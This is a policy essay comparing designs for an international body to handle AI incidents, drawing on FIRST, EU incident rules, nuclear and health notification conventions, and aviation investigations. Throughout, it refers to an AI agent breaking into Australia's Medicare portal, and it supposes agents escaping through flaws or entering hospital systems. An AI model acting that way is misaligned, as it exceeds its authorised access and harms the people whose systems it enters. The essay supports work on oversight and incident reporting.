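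A response team needs people to vouch for it because a stranger's urgent request looks much like an attacker's. When junk traffic flooded Estonia's banks and government websites in 2007, the head of the country's response team needed network operators abroad to cut off the sources, and most had never heard of him. A few engineers whom the operators trusted were in Tallinn around that time for a conference and vouched for him, and the operators then acted on his requests. A new AI incident body would start with no such reputation, so it would do well to recruit people whom foreign teams already know.

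FIRST doesn't receive incident reports or investigate anything, and its members do that work among themselves. FIRST's directory could have helped OpenAI's security team find a person in Canberra instead of a public inbox, but no FIRST rule would have required the company to check the directory.

### When the host country's law reaches in

In May 2019 the United States put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on its list of firms that need a licence to receive American technology. American law applied to FIRST even though most of its members were elsewhere, and FIRST suspended Huawei that September because of the export controls. Huawei's equipment carries internet traffic in many countries, so being able to reach its security team was useful.

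American export rules generally don't cover publicly available information, but they can cover the confidential technical details that an incident body exists to share. An AI incident body in the United States could publish a notice that agents had escaped through a certain flaw with little difficulty. However, it might need a licence to tell a foreign company on a US trade restriction list how a model found the flaw, and officials can take weeks to grant one. The body could reduce the problem by publishing early or by getting a standing licence for urgent warnings.

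In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST suspended all its Russian and Belarusian members, both government teams and private security companies. Unlike in the Huawei case, no single rule named the teams. FIRST's board made the decision while governments were adding sanctions every week, and it's hard to tell how much legal risk, the wish to take a position, and members' reluctance to share with Russian teams each influenced it.

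The RIPE Network Coordination Centre, a Dutch association that allocates internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, chose differently. Ukraine asked it that same month to withdraw Russian organisations' addresses, and its board refused, arguing that wars and political disputes should not decide who can communicate. This policy protected most Russian members, but the association still has to obey European sanctions, so it freezes the registrations of members on the sanctions list.

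### The network of AI institutes

Governments agreed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to link their AI safety institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which became chair. China was not a member. Australia joined before it had its own institute.

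The founding members listed four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and helping more countries take part. They then ran joint tests of the same models to find out why institutes got different results. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The new name dropped "safety", as the American and British institutes had already done with theirs, and described the work the members were actually doing.

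None of this gives the network a role in incidents. It has no duty officer and no agreed form of warning, and Canberra can't learn from a shared testing method that a model has broken into a portal. The network's value to an incident body is its contacts. Staff at the American and Australian institutes could know each other by name, but in the Medicare case Australia's institute learned of the breach on the same day as the prime minister's office, after officials had passed OpenAI's email up through the government.

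### Europe's response teams and the AI Office

A 2016 European Union directive required every member state to have a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and linked the teams in the CSIRTs Network. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supplies the network's secretariat. Under the directive's 2022 replacement, important organisations that suffer a significant incident must send their national authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. If the incident affects other member states, the authorities must tell those states and ENISA.

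This is the most complete working example of a cross-border federation, but it depends on the victim noticing the incident. If an agent had read files on a statistics portal in Portugal and the portal's staff hadn't noticed, Portugal would have had nothing to pass on to Finland. The directive also lets each state withhold information if it judges that disclosure would harm its essential national security interests.

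Developers report to the AI Office instead. The AI Act sets them no fixed deadline, but a July 2025 code of practice does. Its signatories, including OpenAI, promise a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. If the Medicare breach counted as serious, a report would have been due by about 17 August, more than three weeks before Services Australia got its email. But that report would have gone to the AI Office, which the Act doesn't expressly require to alert the CSIRTs Network or the Australian government. A written procedure between the AI Office and ENISA would fix this problem within the EU without a new law.

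### The American and Chinese channel

After a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Washington calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. It is unclear whether that exchange took place or whether the channel has carried any reports.

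Crisis channels between rival governments have a mixed record. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1987 have worked better, because officers staff them day and night and send notices in agreed formats. In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use the centres' link for cyber incidents too, and the Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the presidential election. Russia received the warning, but the link could not ensure a frank reply.

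A fixed message format would matter more for an AI channel than the seniority of the officials using it. If an American developer's agent broke into a Chinese hospital, the Chinese government would most urgently want to know whether somebody had ordered it. A short notice giving the network addresses the agent used, the time it started and whether the developer has stopped it would let Chinese engineers check part of the American account themselves. A channel between two governments would still leave out Australia and every other country whose computers an agent might enter.

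### Three designs

A body that serves many countries could be one international centre, a federation of national bodies, or a small secretariat, based in a neutral state, that connects national teams.

| Design | Who pays | Which law binds it | What a large state could block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single international centre | Member states, on a fixed scale | Its treaty, and national laws that make developers report | The treaty, its share of the budget, and reports from its own developers |
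| Federation of national bodies | Each government, for its own body | Each body's national law, and an agreement on passing warnings | Warnings from its own body, but not those between other members |
| Neutral secretariat in a small state | Several governments and foundations, and perhaps dues from teams | The host's law, with any immunity the host grants | Its developers' participation, export licences, and the secretariat's access to banks and software |

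An international centre would do most for countries without a team of their own. Nuclear power provides a precedent for agreeing quickly on reporting rules. The Soviet Union didn't tell its neighbours about the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, and monitors at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. Within five months states had adopted a convention requiring them to notify one another, through the International Atomic Energy Agency or directly, of accidents whose radiation might cross a border. The World Health Organization's rules deal better with governments that don't report. It may act on unofficial reports of an outbreak and ask the government concerned to verify them, so a government can't hide a case from it just by saying nothing. An AI centre could accept reports from victims and researchers on the same terms.

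The states most likely to object would supply much of the money. On the United Nations' current scale, the United States pays 22 per cent and China about 20, so together they would pay $8.4 million of a $20 million budget. After President Trump gave notice in January 2025 that the United States would leave the World Health Organization, the organisation cut its planned two-year budget by about a fifth. An AI centre could cap each member's share at 10 per cent, which would limit the loss from any one departure to $2 million, though smaller states would have to pay more. A cap wouldn't help if the United States never joined. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Most frontier developers are American, so without the United States the centre would learn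 about escaped agents mainly from the people whose systems the agents had entered.

A federation requires less of governments, because each keeps its own body. This arrangement has worked for aviation investigations. Under International Civil Aviation Organization rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the inquiry, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated it may each send a representative. In the Medicare portal case, these rules would have put Australia in charge and given it a named American counterpart with a duty to help obtain OpenAI's logs. The countries needn't agree on the findings. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in 2019, Ethiopia had the flight recorders read in France instead of the United States. The American accident board later published its own comments because it thought the final report had left them out.

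If American law had required OpenAI to tell a national body on 12 August, and a federation's rules had given that body a day to warn the affected country, the Australian government would have known by 13 August instead of 19 September. But the American body could delay the warning, for instance while its government decided whether to keep the flaw secret. The federation's rules would need to make each member send a minimal notice, naming the affected system and its vulnerability, without waiting for any other agency's consent. Members could leave out the developer's name and supply it later.

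Many countries also have no incident response body that could join a federation. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 per cent, at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and cross-border exchange and joint exercises were among the clearest gaps. The assessment may miss unpublished arrangements, and it does not show whether the published ones work. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation that the Chinese government has promoted. Renmin University and Beijing's AI safety institute wrote the report, with a Cambridge researcher as one of the leaders, and contributors included Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent. In a federation, members with a working team would have to stand in for those without one, as they already do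 informally for ordinary cyberattacks.

A neutral secretariat could start smaller than the other options. It would run a directory, agree formats for warnings, organise exercises and help members find the right contact in another country at any hour. Eleven governments paying $200,000 each could keep two people on duty around the clock, and losing one would cut income by less than a tenth. American and Chinese teams could both belong without either reporting to the other's government.

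Switzerland has the most experience hosting international bodies. The International Committee of the Red Cross is a private association under Swiss law, but an agreement with the Swiss government protects its premises and archives and shields its staff from having to testify. A similar agreement would protect developers' reports from Swiss courts better than an ordinary American university could protect them from American courts. But it would not protect the secretariat from American sanctions. In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions that covered Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and that his bank accounts in Britain were frozen. Microsoft denied that it had suspended services to the court.

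Besides a neutral address, a secretariat would therefore need servers, email and a bank that don't depend on one foreign government's permission. American law can also compel an American cloud company to hand over data that it stores abroad. The simplest protection would be for the secretariat to hold very little data. It would pass most messages between national teams in encrypted form and keep only the time, the sender and the recipient. It could prove that a warning had gone out on 13 August, but the national teams would have to investigate why the agent had broken in.
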